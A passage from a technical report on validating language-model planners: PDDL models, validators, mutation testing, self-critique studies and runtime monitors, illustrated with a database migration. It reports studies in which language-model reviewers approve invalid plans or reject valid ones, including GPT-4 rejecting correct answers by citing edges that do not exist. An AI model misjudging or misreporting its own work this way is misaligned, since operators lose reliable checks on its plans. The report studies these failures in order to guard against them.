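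With the faulty `delete-old`, the model checker no longer reports any violation of the rule that the data must exist somewhere. Every sequence that reaches the goal copies the data before deleting it. A different rule, which requires the old server to have the database for as long as it answers users, does expose the fault. The sequence `start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `delete-old`, `switch`, `resume-writes` breaks this rule and still reaches the goal.

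Each run of the remedy covers only one initial state and one goal, although Shrinah and Eder note that existing methods already needed a specific initial state and a fixed set of objects. They also limit the remedy to planners that never include unnecessary steps, which nobody can assume of a language model.

For an independent model, the counterexamples that this method discards can still matter. A validator will reject `delete-old` as a plan for the migration because it doesn't reach the goal. But if somebody asks the agent to free up space on the old server, the goal may only be that `old-exists` is false. `delete-old` is then a valid plan under the faulty model, and the company loses its data. An agent may also stop halfway through a good plan, so the intermediate states matter too. The company should first fix the counterexamples that reach the goal, and try the others on the spare servers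 before dismissing them.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA used both test plans and model checking on the Remote Agent, the software that controlled its Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in 1999. Cesta and colleagues describe how engineers generated hundreds of plans from various initial states and goals. A plan checker then compared the plans with a list of correctness requirements, which the engineers had validated before the checker used them.

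Choosing the test cases was difficult. Engineers usually use coverage to decide when they have tested enough, but the usual coverage measures suit planners poorly because a planner's search is complex and the range of possible inputs and outputs is enormous. Validating the domain model also involved inspecting sample plans by hand. Cesta and colleagues call such inspection slow, expensive and error-prone, and say these drawbacks motivated research on automatic plan checkers.

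Researchers also applied model checkers to the domain models of the Remote Agent's planner and of Livingstone, its diagnosis program. Model checking was then new for planning models. An early study in 1998 had tried three model checkers on simple planning domains.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Engineers who tidy up the independent model, or translate it for another tool, need to know whether the new version still describes the same domain. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, present a program that compares two domain files without needing any particular problem. Their definition of equivalence uses the reach set of a domain model D. For a given set of objects, this set contains every pair of states (s, s′) such that some sequence of D's actions leads from s to s′:

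Γ(D, Obj) = {(s, s′) : some sequence of actions in D leads from s to s′}

Two models D₁ and D₂ are functionally equivalent if some one-to-one renaming F of the predicates gives

Γ(F(D₁), Obj) = Γ(D₂, Obj) for every set of objects Obj

Nobody can list the states for every possible set of objects, so D-VAL compares the actions instead:

1. It removes redundant actions. For each action, a planner looks for a sequence of other actions with the same overall effects. For example, an action `prepare` that starts the new server and pauses writes only combines two existing actions.
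2. It counts the remaining actions, called primitive actions. Both models must have the same number.
3. It passes the rest of the problem to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. The solver looks for a renaming that matches every primitive action in one model with an action of the same structure in the other. A predicate must get the same new name in every action.

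Shrinah and colleagues prove that this method always gives the right answer for "simple" domains, in which no two actions have similar effects. In other domains, D-VAL can sometimes prove equivalence but can never disprove it. A lift with separate `up` and `down` actions is not a simple domain, because both actions remove the lift from one floor and put it on another. Four of the 13 competition domains in their experiments were not simple. In a benchmark of 75 comparisons, D-VAL confirmed equivalence in less than 43 seconds for every domain they examined. It covers only a basic part of PDDL, and both models must describe states with the same number of facts.

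Two models are functionally equivalent if they can solve the same problems, possibly with different plans. This standard is too weak for a model that checks plans. For example, the faulty version of the database action table does not require writes to be off for `copy`. Whenever it copies with writes on, the full table can reach the same state by pausing writes, copying and resuming writes. The two models therefore have the same reach set, but only the faulty one accepts the four-step plan that loses data.

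D-VAL does not support conditions with a "not", so someone would first have to replace this one with a fact `writes-off`. D-VAL would then distinguish the models, but only because the reach sets would include meaningless states in which writes are neither on nor off. Engineers who need two versions to accept the same plans should compare each action's preconditions and effects directly, though even a perfect match shows only that the new version is as good as the old one.

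### How well language models write and judge domain models

A company might want a language model to both write the independent model and test it. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models from 2025 and earlier do each task. They collected 1,801 PDDL files, selected 103 good domains and had computer science graduates describe each one in English. The descriptions explain what each action is for but leave out its preconditions and effects, so that the language model has to infer them. The researchers used two domains as examples and 101 as tests.

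The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of generated conditions that are correct with the share of correct conditions that the language model generated. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the 16 models:

| Measure | First attempt | After up to three corrections of syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Files that a PDDL parser accepts | 72.3% | 89.1% |
| F1 for preconditions | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| F1 for effects | 58.8% | 67.3% |

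Unreadable files seem to score zero, so part of the shortfall is due to syntax. If they do score zero, readable files averaged about 80% for preconditions before the corrections and 73% after them, probably because the files that needed syntax corrections also contained more errors of meaning. Hu and colleagues analysed errors by hand and found that most were omitted preconditions or effects. Descriptions that spelled out the conditions improved the results, so a company should give the language model the copying tool's manual, not just a summary.

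The language model did much worse as a judge. Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, write domain files, then asked people and a language model to look for errors of meaning in them. The language model was right 55.0% of the time, little better than tossing a coin, and found 45.0% of the errors. The published figures are consistent with a sample in which half the files were faulty and the language model flagged 45% of the faulty files and 35% of the correct ones.

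Newer models are much better at a related task. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher gave language models the 12 domains with planted errors and asked for corrections. In one version, the models saw only the faulty domain file, so they had to rely on the names of actions and facts. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached an F1 score of 0.38. GLM 5.2, an open model from June 2026, reached 0.87. Of its changes, 93% were correct, and it found 83% of the necessary corrections. The repair program that always passed its tests scored 0.49. This task is too different from the one behind the 55% figure for a direct comparison, but that figure probably no longer describes the best models.

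GLM 5.2's repairs still satisfied only 82% of the test plans on average, and only 6% in one domain. When the language models also saw the test plans, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best pass rate, at 92%. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that such repairs are not yet reliable on their own. They ran each experiment only once per domain. They also left out a domain with deliberately misleading names, so a company whose files use obscure abbreviations should expect worse results. Running the test plans through a validator takes little time, so the company can let a language model propose corrections and accept only those that pass every test.

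### Feedback from plans and landmarks

Oswald and colleagues built a system in which a language model revises its own domain file in response to such tests. The language model first writes the file from an English description, one action at a time. The system then uses two kinds of feedback, both from a correct reference model.

For plan feedback, the validator VAL runs up to ten plans that should work, two for each of five problems, and reports where they fail. Landmark feedback uses sets of actions, called landmarks, and every correct plan must include at least one action from each set. The system generates plans from the new domain file and reports any plan that includes no action from one of the sets. In the database example, `pause-writes` is a landmark on its own. If the generated `copy` lacked the condition on writes, every plan that should work would still pass, but the four-step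 plan would fail the landmark test. Plan feedback can therefore reveal that a model is too strict, and landmark feedback can reveal that it is too permissive.

The system can send one message at random, or try several messages and continue from the revision that accepts the most feedback plans. Oswald and colleagues scored each result on five other problems, averaging its pass rates in the forward and reverse tests that SPAR also used. They ran each setting 20 times in each of eight domains, some created for the study. The table shows the average score, with the number of perfect scores out of 160 runs in brackets.

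| Feedback, with search | gpt-5-mini | gpt-5-nano | deepseek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% (17) | 46% (30) | 44% (13) |
| Plans | 68% (28) | 65% (46) | 46% (17) |
| Landmarks | 72% (27) | 61% (42) | 51% (20) |
| Both | 71% (34) | 66% (43) | 48% (18) |

Feedback clearly helped the two GPT-5 models but made little difference to deepseek-chat. No kind of feedback was best in every domain, and combining the two kinds sometimes made the results worse.

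With both kinds of feedback, gpt-5-mini produced at least one perfect file in every domain, though in one domain it did so in only one of 20 runs. A company without the reference model would have to use its own test plans to identify a perfect file. It could still supply landmarks, since an engineer who can't write a full domain model may know that every safe migration pauses writes.

### Measuring the check with planted faults

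All these tests examine the independent model on its own. To measure how well the whole check works, developers can plant faults in a copy of the planner's model, let the planner plan with that copy and count how many of the resulting bad plans the check rejects. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Measuring coverage, here the number of actions that the test cases exercise, is a poor substitute. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found that tests with high coverage do not necessarily detect many planted faults.

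Many faults never lead to a bad plan. The database table contains nine preconditions and seven effects. Suppose an engineer deletes one of these at a time and asks a planner for a shortest plan:

| Result | Deletions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is bad | 3 | `switch` no longer requires `copied`, so the plan is `switch`, `delete-old` |
| The plan may be bad, depending on which shortest plan the planner picks | 1 | `delete-old` no longer requires `new-serving` |
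| The planner finds no plan | 6 | `copy` no longer makes `copied` true |
| The plan is still good | 6 | `switch` no longer makes `old-serving` false |

A fault can test the check only if it leads to a bad plan. Some faults that are harmless in one problem would lead to a bad plan with other goals or initial states, so the engineer should use a variety of problems.

Suppose the company plants 40 faults in a larger model, one at a time. In 34 cases the planner returns a plan that fails on the spare servers, and the check rejects 31 of these plans. The detection rate is 31/34, or 91%. Because the sample is small, the company should also calculate a 95% interval. With p = 31/34, n = 34 and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives

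(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.77 to 0.97

The true rate for faults of this kind is plausibly between 77% and 97%. Dividing by all 40 faults would give 78%, but that would count letting a good plan through as a failure of the check. The three bad plans that passed are worth examining because each points to a gap in the independent model.

A check that refused every plan would have a detection rate of 100%, so the company must also measure false rejects. Suppose the check refuses three of 60 plans that worked on the spare servers. The false-reject rate is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%. If 100 of the next 1,000 plans are bad, the check will refuse about 91 bad plans and 45 good ones. At a false-reject rate of 14%, it would refuse 126 good plans, so most refusals would be mistakes, and engineers who noticed this would probably start to override them.

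The check probably detects a larger share of planted faults than of natural ones. Deleting a random condition from the planner's model leaves the independent model untouched, but a natural error may come from a manual that both modellers used, and so appear in both models. Engineers can also delete only conditions that the planner's model contains, so they can't reproduce an omission like the nightly billing job, which is in neither model. And some planted faults are cruder than any a competent modeller would introduce, such as the one that leads to switching users to an empty server.

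More realistic faults make a better test. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) describes LLMorpheus, a method in which a language model proposes faults that suit their context and look more like real mistakes. The company can also reuse errors from its own incident reports. The operators of Earth Observing-1, for example, could have reused the five modelling errors that its flight record describes in detail. Such samples are usually small, however. Even if a check caught all five errors, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 57% to 100%.

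## Self-review and outside validators for language-model planners

Once the company has tested its independent model, it can use the model to improve plans as well as judge them. If the planner is a language model, a program can send each rejection back to it and ask for another plan. The language model can also review its own plans, which takes less work because it requires no PDDL file. Researchers have been comparing the two methods since 2023, and their results seem to conflict because they ran their experiments differently.

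### The loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. A program gives the language model the rules, the initial state and the goal, and the language model proposes a plan.
2. A parser turns the reply into a list of actions.
3. A validator checks the plan and, if it is valid, the program returns it.
4. If the plan is invalid, the program adds the plan and an error message to the prompt, and the language model tries again.
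5. The loop ends when a plan passes or when the budget runs out, usually after 10 or 15 rounds.

The error message can contain more or less detail. Suppose the language model proposes `copy`, `delete-old` for the database migration. There are three common kinds of feedback:

- **Pass or fail:** the plan is invalid.
- **First error:** `copy` fails at step 1 because the new server isn't running and writes are on.
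- **All errors:** `copy` fails as above, `delete-old` fails at step 2 because the new server isn't answering users, and the plan misses the goal for the same reason.

If the budget runs out, the program should report that it has no plan rather than return the last attempt, which the validator has just rejected.

If the validator never passes an invalid plan, every plan the loop returns is valid under the validator's model. The loop returns a plan only if the language model proposes a valid one at some point.

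### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, developed this loop into a general design called LLM-Modulo. They argue that language models cannot plan or verify plans by themselves, but are useful as "approximate knowledge sources" whose suggestions other programs check. As evidence, they cite their earlier tests, in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal.

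LLM-Modulo replaces the single validator with a set of critics. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold or whether the plan stays within a budget. VAL or a simulator can serve as a hard critic. Soft critics assess style and preferences, such as whether a plan is easy for people to follow, and may be language models. The loop returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it. Until then, a controller combines the critics' messages into one prompt and can ask for a different kind of plan if the attempts are too similar. Some critics also suggest a replacement for part of the plan.

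Kambhampati and colleagues divide the work as follows:

| Task | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Suggests actions, preconditions and effects | Experts correct and approve it, once per domain |
| Problem | Helps to complete a vague request | Users settle the details, once per problem |
| Critics | Suggests which critics to use and writes code for some | Experts supervise |
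| Plans | Proposes and revises them | No role |
| Formats | Converts each plan into the form a critic needs | No role |

They deliberately keep people out of plan revision because involving them would take too much time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer. They compare the second problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

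For an independent check, the expert's approval of the domain model matters most, because the language model that plans also helped to draft it.

Anyone with a PDDL file could give it to a classical planner and do without the language model. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it works, but they defend LLM-Modulo for problems that no single formal model covers, such as NASA mission planning, where each reviewer can say only that they have no objection to a plan. Independent checking is another reason to keep the language model. If a classical planner used the domain model to find a plan, that model could not then check the plan independently. A language model's plan at least draws on a second source of information about the domain.

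In the first case study, VAL's feedback raised GPT-4's success rate to 82% in the blocks world within 15 rounds and to 70% in Logistics. When names were obscured, the blocks world rate was only about 10%. The second case study used a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved at most 0.7% of the tasks. Ten rounds of feedback from automated critics increased success about sixfold, but most tasks remained unsolved.

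### How a loop adds to a checker's mistakes

The promise of correct plans depends on the checker being sound. The effect of an unsound one is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that a proposal is valid. If the tries are independent, the probability that n of them include at least one valid plan is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one correct plan is 98.6% in 12 independent tries and 99.0% in 13. A language model that is wrong 70% of the time could therefore be a good planner if paired with a perfect checker.

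Now let f be the share of invalid plans that the checker passes and r the share of valid plans that it refuses. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is

(1 − p)f / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

With p = 0.3, f = 0.05 and r = 0, it is 0.035/0.335, or about 10%. A checker that stops 95% of invalid plans thus still lets through one bad plan for every nine good ones, because the language model produces so many bad ones. The result depends heavily on the planner:

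| Valid proposals | Accepted plans that are invalid |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |

These figures assume that every task is equally hard. The risk is greater when the language model cannot solve some of the tasks. If all 13 of its plans for a task are invalid, a checker with f = 0.05 has a 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%, probability of passing at least one of them.

Suppose the language model always solves 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 70. On average, 30% of its proposals are still valid. But the loop now returns 30 valid plans and about 34 invalid ones, so more than half of the plans it returns are wrong. With a sound validator, the loop would have returned the same 30 valid plans and reported failure on the other 70 tasks.

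### GPT-4 as its own reviewer

In the first of the self-review experiments, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 random tasks from the blocks world. GPT-4 wrote each plan and then, in a separate call, judged it and explained any faults. The loop ran until GPT-4 approved a plan or had made 15 attempts. VAL then checked the final plans.

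Of 100 tasks, GPT-4 solved 40 with a single attempt, 55 with self-review and 88 when VAL replaced it as the reviewer. In the self-review loop, GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. As a result, 41% of the 92 plans it approved were invalid.

The figure of 38 approvals out of 45 invalid plans counts only the plan on which each loop ended, and a loop normally ends when the reviewer approves something. It omits invalid plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected in earlier rounds, so it is not the rate at which GPT-4 approves the invalid plans it sees. Given enough rounds, almost any imperfect reviewer would seem to approve nearly all invalid plans by this measure.

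*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a better estimate of the rate for individual plans. GPT-4 judged 500 blocks-world plans, and it approved 64 of the 345 invalid ones (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones (15%). (These counts imply 82% accuracy, but the same table lists 71.8%, so one of the figures may be an error.) If 40% of proposals are valid, the formula above predicts that 25% of approved plans would be invalid. The loop's 41% is higher, probably in part because most of its rounds go to tasks that GPT-4 can't solve.

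Stechly and colleagues also ran the full loop on 100 tasks in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver assigns colours to points so that no two linked points have the same colour. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times without feedback, and a sound checker picked out a correct answer if there was one.

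| Domain | One attempt | Self-review | Sound checker, pass or fail | Sound checker, first error | Sound checker, all errors | 15 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | not tested | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Blocks world | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Blocks world, obscured names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Self-review lowered the score in three of the four domains, though the drop was large only in graph colouring. There, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing edges that did not exist, and the loop went on to worse answers. When the names in planning problems were obscured, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. A language model reviewer can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient.

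The exception is the ordinary blocks world, where self-review raised the score from 40% to 55%. This is probably the same experiment that Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023, so it does not count as a second confirmation.

### Whether the error message matters

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback has little effect, and that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound checker. Their results support this in three domains, but not in the ordinary blocks world, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the tasks when it was told the first error and only 60% when it was told just that the plan had failed. The 2023 experiment found a smaller difference in the same direction, with 43 of 50 tasks solved against 37. In both studies, listing every error was no better than giving the first one. A loop built around VAL should therefore return the first error, which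 VAL's verbose mode already supplies.

The repeated prompts also test the assumption that tries are independent. If GPT-4 had an independent 40% chance of solving each blocks world task on every try, 15 tries would solve more than 99.9% of the tasks. It solved 68%, and 25 tries raised this only to 72%. GPT-4 kept failing on the same hard tasks, so the calculation of 99% from 13 tries is a best case. A company can record how many tasks the loop has solved after each round with its own language model, and set the budget where the total levels off.

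### When self-review works

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). They tested an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 600 blocks world tasks, each with three to five blocks. The planning prompt contained 16 worked examples, and the loop allowed ten rounds of review. The researchers used VAL to judge the final plans but not within the loop.

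Gemini solved 49.8% of the tasks on its first attempt and 85.5% after reviewing its own plans. Taking a majority vote across five separate reviews of each plan raised the figure to 89.3%. Gemini solved 91.5% in a loop that used a validator's verdicts instead of self-review.

The instructions to the reviewer explain much of the gain. For each action, the prompt told Gemini to look up the preconditions, check whether they held and write out the resulting state. This is what a validator does, except that a language model carries out the steps. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one after another, on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks:

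| Review prompt | First attempt | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, numbered procedure, eight example reviews, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% |
| The same with one review per plan | 56.2% | 79.7% |
| Without the example reviews | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Also without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the numbered procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

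With the barest prompt, self-review achieved almost nothing, as sceptics would have predicted. Calls to Gemini also fell by nearly half between the third row and the last, which suggests that Gemini approved plans sooner when it had no procedure to follow. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 received the rules but no instructions on what form the review should take. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the researchers asked for the review.

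The language models differed too. With the simpler review prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on the blocks world. The choice of tasks explains some of the remaining difference between the studies. Both groups found that self-review helped in the ordinary blocks world, and the one large drop was in graph colouring, which Bohnet and colleagues did not test. Both groups also tested obscured names, where Gemini improved from 22.3% to 37.8%, while GPT-4 had fallen from 4% to zero.

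For the best result, the researchers chose example reviews whose verdicts agreed with a PDDL validator. This outside help seems to have mattered little, since the table shows a drop of only 0.2 percentage points without the examples.

A more serious reservation is that self-review can give the user an invalid plan that the reviewer has approved. Self-review with votes came within about two points of the 91.5% solved by the loop with a validator, but it ended on an invalid plan on 10.7% of the tasks, and the reviewer may have approved those plans. The loop with a validator can report when it has failed. Bohnet and colleagues found that wrong approvals were the reviewer's most frequent error and that wrong refusals were very rare. The difference in tasks solved was also larger on the tasks with up to seven blocks, where self-review with the simpler prompt solved 79.5% and the loop with a validator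 solved 92.7%.

Self-review can help a language model find a plan, but passing the review is weak evidence that the plan is valid. Self-review also requires an extra call to the language model in every round, whereas VAL usually checks a plan in a fraction of a second. The company should use VAL to apply any rules that exist in PDDL. If the rules haven't been written formally, a review that works through each action is much better than a general request to look for mistakes.

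### Stronger planners

All these language models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, both alone and in a loop with a sound plan checker. They ran the loop for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier if the results levelled off or the cost grew too high.

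| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, plans of at least 20 steps | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 16% | $131 | $535 |

On the long blocks world tasks, the loop levelled off within seven rounds. Seven independent tries with a 24% chance each would have solved about 85% of the tasks. The loop solved more than that, so o1-preview must have benefited from the feedback. For Sokoban, the same calculation gives 61%, well above the actual 44%, which suggests that o1-preview got stuck on some puzzles, as GPT-4 had.

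The loop raised the smaller o1-mini's score on the long blocks world tasks from 1% to only 10%. Although a checker can recognise a valid plan, the language model still has to come up with one.

The language models that Corrêa and colleagues tested are newer and stronger still. Their tasks were also much harder than those in the self-review experiments, with up to 477 blocks instead of five or seven. Each language model had one attempt per task, without tools or feedback, and VAL discarded every invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues gave the classical planners 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The totals were 245 of 360 tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, but the results varied greatly by domain:

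| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 34 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 23 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 25 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 45 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 33 |

Gemini did best where plans repeat a simple pattern. Running both planners and keeping any plan that VAL accepted would solve at least 279 tasks, the sum of the higher figure in each row. This would take a lot of computing power, because the language models run on large clusters of specialised chips, while a classical planner runs on one processor core and often needs only seconds.

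Within the GPT family, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The claim that language models cannot find plans is therefore out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues' other point, that a language model's output is not guaranteed to be correct, still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and VAL was needed to identify them.

Stronger planners produce fewer invalid plans, so an imperfect checker lets fewer errors through. If 68% of proposals are valid, as in Gemini's case, and a checker passes 5% of the invalid ones, only about 2% of the accepted plans would be wrong. But stronger planners also write longer plans, which makes the check more necessary. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729, far too many for a person to check by eye. The experiment did not include self-review, so it does not show how reliably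 these models would judge their own plans.

### Keeping corrections in the prompt

A validator's error message normally helps with one task and then disappears. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, save the corrections and reuse them. Their method works in four steps:

1. The prompt describes a set of functions without giving their code. One function, for example, lists the actions that are possible in a given state. The language model writes out what each function would return as it plans.
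2. A simulator runs the plan and finds the first action that breaks a rule.
3. A symbolic program supplies the correct output for that call, and the method adds it to the prompt as an example.
4. After a set of training tasks, the prompt stays fixed, and the language model solves new tasks in a single call without a checker.

In the database domain, suppose a language model plans to copy the data while writes are on. The correction would list `start-new` and `pause-writes` as the possible actions when `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `writes-on` and `new-up` are true. The model can then avoid the mistake in its next plan. Kumar and Cohen correct only the first broken rule because later errors may just be consequences of it.

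Researchers tested DeepSeek V3, a language model from 2024, on finding routes between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. A plan was valid if it never left the grid or crossed a wall, and successful if it also reached the goal.

| Method | Valid | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% | 0% |
| Complete example solutions, 20,000 characters | 21% | 9% |
| Self-review, five rounds | 51% | 44% |
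| Majority vote of five answers | 59% | 45% |
| Saved corrections from 60 training tasks, 2,000 characters | 89% | 89% |

A complete solution shows a route that works, but the reader has to infer which moves the walls block. The short corrections give this information directly. In the grid domains, they can also identify legal moves that lengthen the route, so some of the increase in successful plans may come from planning advice rather than clearer rules.

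The symbolic program does not have to be perfect, since its corrections still helped when the researchers randomly corrupted them or had another language model write them instead, though they helped less as they became less reliable. But 11% of the routes were invalid, and the finished method has no checker to catch them. A company that already has a validator can add the saved corrections to the prompt and keep the validator running, which should reduce the number of rounds while keeping the validator's guarantee.

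### Acting one step at a time

Many agents choose one action, carry it out and then choose the next, instead of writing a complete plan first. In experiments with hidden PDDL models, published in October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared both approaches on 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution. In the step-by-step version, an agent could query the current state at any time, but the attempt ended if it tried an action whose preconditions did not hold.

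GPT-4o did best both with complete plans and step by step. It solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) with complete plans, when prompted to reason before answering, and 16 (40%) step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting step by step need not be harder, because an agent can always read the task, work out a whole plan and then carry it out. The agents didn't do this. They checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two-thirds of their attempts on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

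One version of the agent had a critic, a second call to the same language model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. Impossible actions ended 66% of the attempts on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's refusals used up the budget, so the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so it had no new information. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest replacing the critic with a sound validator, which would stop every impossible action, though they did not test whether the agents would then recover.

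The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite because the prompting methods under test were meant for language models without special training in reasoning. All four models were old by October 2026, so the 78% and 40% are not upper limits for current systems. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably do better, given their results on the harder tasks of Corrêa and colleagues.

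### Tasks with no solution

The agents and planners in this experiment recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks (8.9%). Of the 22 correct answers among the complete plans, 13 were for a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. Only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks ended with a claim that no plan existed.

The reasoning model o1-preview did somewhat better in the study by Valmeekam and colleagues. It recognised 27 of 100 impossible blocks world tasks, but gave a full plan for 54 of them and an empty answer for the other 19. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, it recognised only 16% of the impossible tasks and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

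When a task is impossible, a loop with a sound validator uses up its budget and ends without a plan. This is safe, but the user cannot tell whether no plan exists or the language model failed to find one. A company with a PDDL model can give such tasks to a classical planner, which may find a plan or prove that there is none. With an unsound checker, impossible tasks are the most dangerous kind, because any plan that passes is wrong.

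### When the planner already knows the rules

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the language model the same rules they used to judge its plans. When GPT-4 picked up a block from the middle of a stack, it broke a rule stated in its prompt. The tests therefore measure reasoning errors, and the validator's model is right by construction. The travel benchmark is a partial exception, because some of its critics apply common-sense expectations, such as a variety of attractions. None of the success rates above measures how well a loop handles model errors, where the planner and the validator have different models of the domain and either may be wrong.

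In that situation, the loop settles every disagreement in the validator's favour. Suppose the independent model wrongly requires the old database to be gone before `resume-writes`. The language model proposes a good plan:

`start-new`, `pause-writes`, `copy`, `switch`, `resume-writes`, `delete-old`

The validator rejects the plan at step 5. The language model swaps the last two steps, and the new plan passes. Under the new plan, the company deletes its only fallback before any user has saved anything on the new server. The first plan contained a warning that the independent model might be wrong, and the revision loop removed it within seconds.

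The program should save the first plan and the reason it was rejected, even when a later plan passes. If one rule causes many of these rejections, an engineer should test it on the spare servers to find out whether the language model often gets the rule wrong or the independent model does. If the language model does, a saved correction in the prompt would help.

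## Checking plans while they run, with learned world models

A validator works out what will happen if the initial state is right, every action succeeds and nobody else touches the servers. Even with a perfect domain file, each of these assumptions can fail during the database migration:

- The problem file says that the old server is answering users, but an engineer moved them to a backup server last week.
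- `copy` stops halfway because the new server's disk is full.
- After the copy, an administrator who doesn't know about the migration turns writes back on.

A runtime monitor can catch such failures by comparing the servers with the model as the plan runs. Stopping the plan at every difference would raise many false alarms, because most facts don't matter to the remaining steps.

### What the rest of a plan needs

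To find the facts that do matter, one starts from the goal and goes through the remaining actions from last to first. At each action, one drops the conditions that the action brings about and adds its preconditions. This is called regression. If ψ is the set of conditions that must hold after action a, the set that must hold before it is

R(ψ, a) = (ψ − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

provided that a doesn't destroy anything in ψ. Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, define regression in this way for plans without negative conditions, though their printed rule also restricts which facts a may add. For the migration, we can treat "not `writes-on`" as one more condition, which `pause-writes` brings about and `resume-writes` destroys.

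| Next action | Conditions that the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| `start-new` | `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `writes-on` |
| `pause-writes` | `new-up`, `old-exists`, `old-serving`, `writes-on` |
| `copy` | `new-up`, `old-exists`, `old-serving`, not `writes-on` |
| `switch` | `copied`, `old-serving`, `old-exists`, not `writes-on` |
| `resume-writes` | `new-serving`, `old-exists`, not `writes-on` |
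| `delete-old` | `new-serving`, `old-exists`, `writes-on` |
| none | `new-serving`, `writes-on`, not `old-exists` |

After `copy`, the monitor therefore checks that `copied`, `old-serving` and `old-exists` are true and that `writes-on` is false. If the administrator has turned writes back on, the last check fails and the agent stops before the switch.

The action table does not list `new-up` as a precondition of `switch`, so the monitor doesn't test it at this point. Regression carries every omission in the domain model over into the monitor. If the new server crashes after the copy, all four conditions still hold, and the agent sends the users to a dead server.

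### Execution monitoring for STRIPS

The STRIPS researchers built such a monitor for their robot. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX1, a program that computes the same sets of conditions, called kernel models. Before each step, it tests them in reverse order, starting with the goal. If it finds one that holds, it carries out the action that follows. The rest of the plan will then succeed if the actions have their listed effects.

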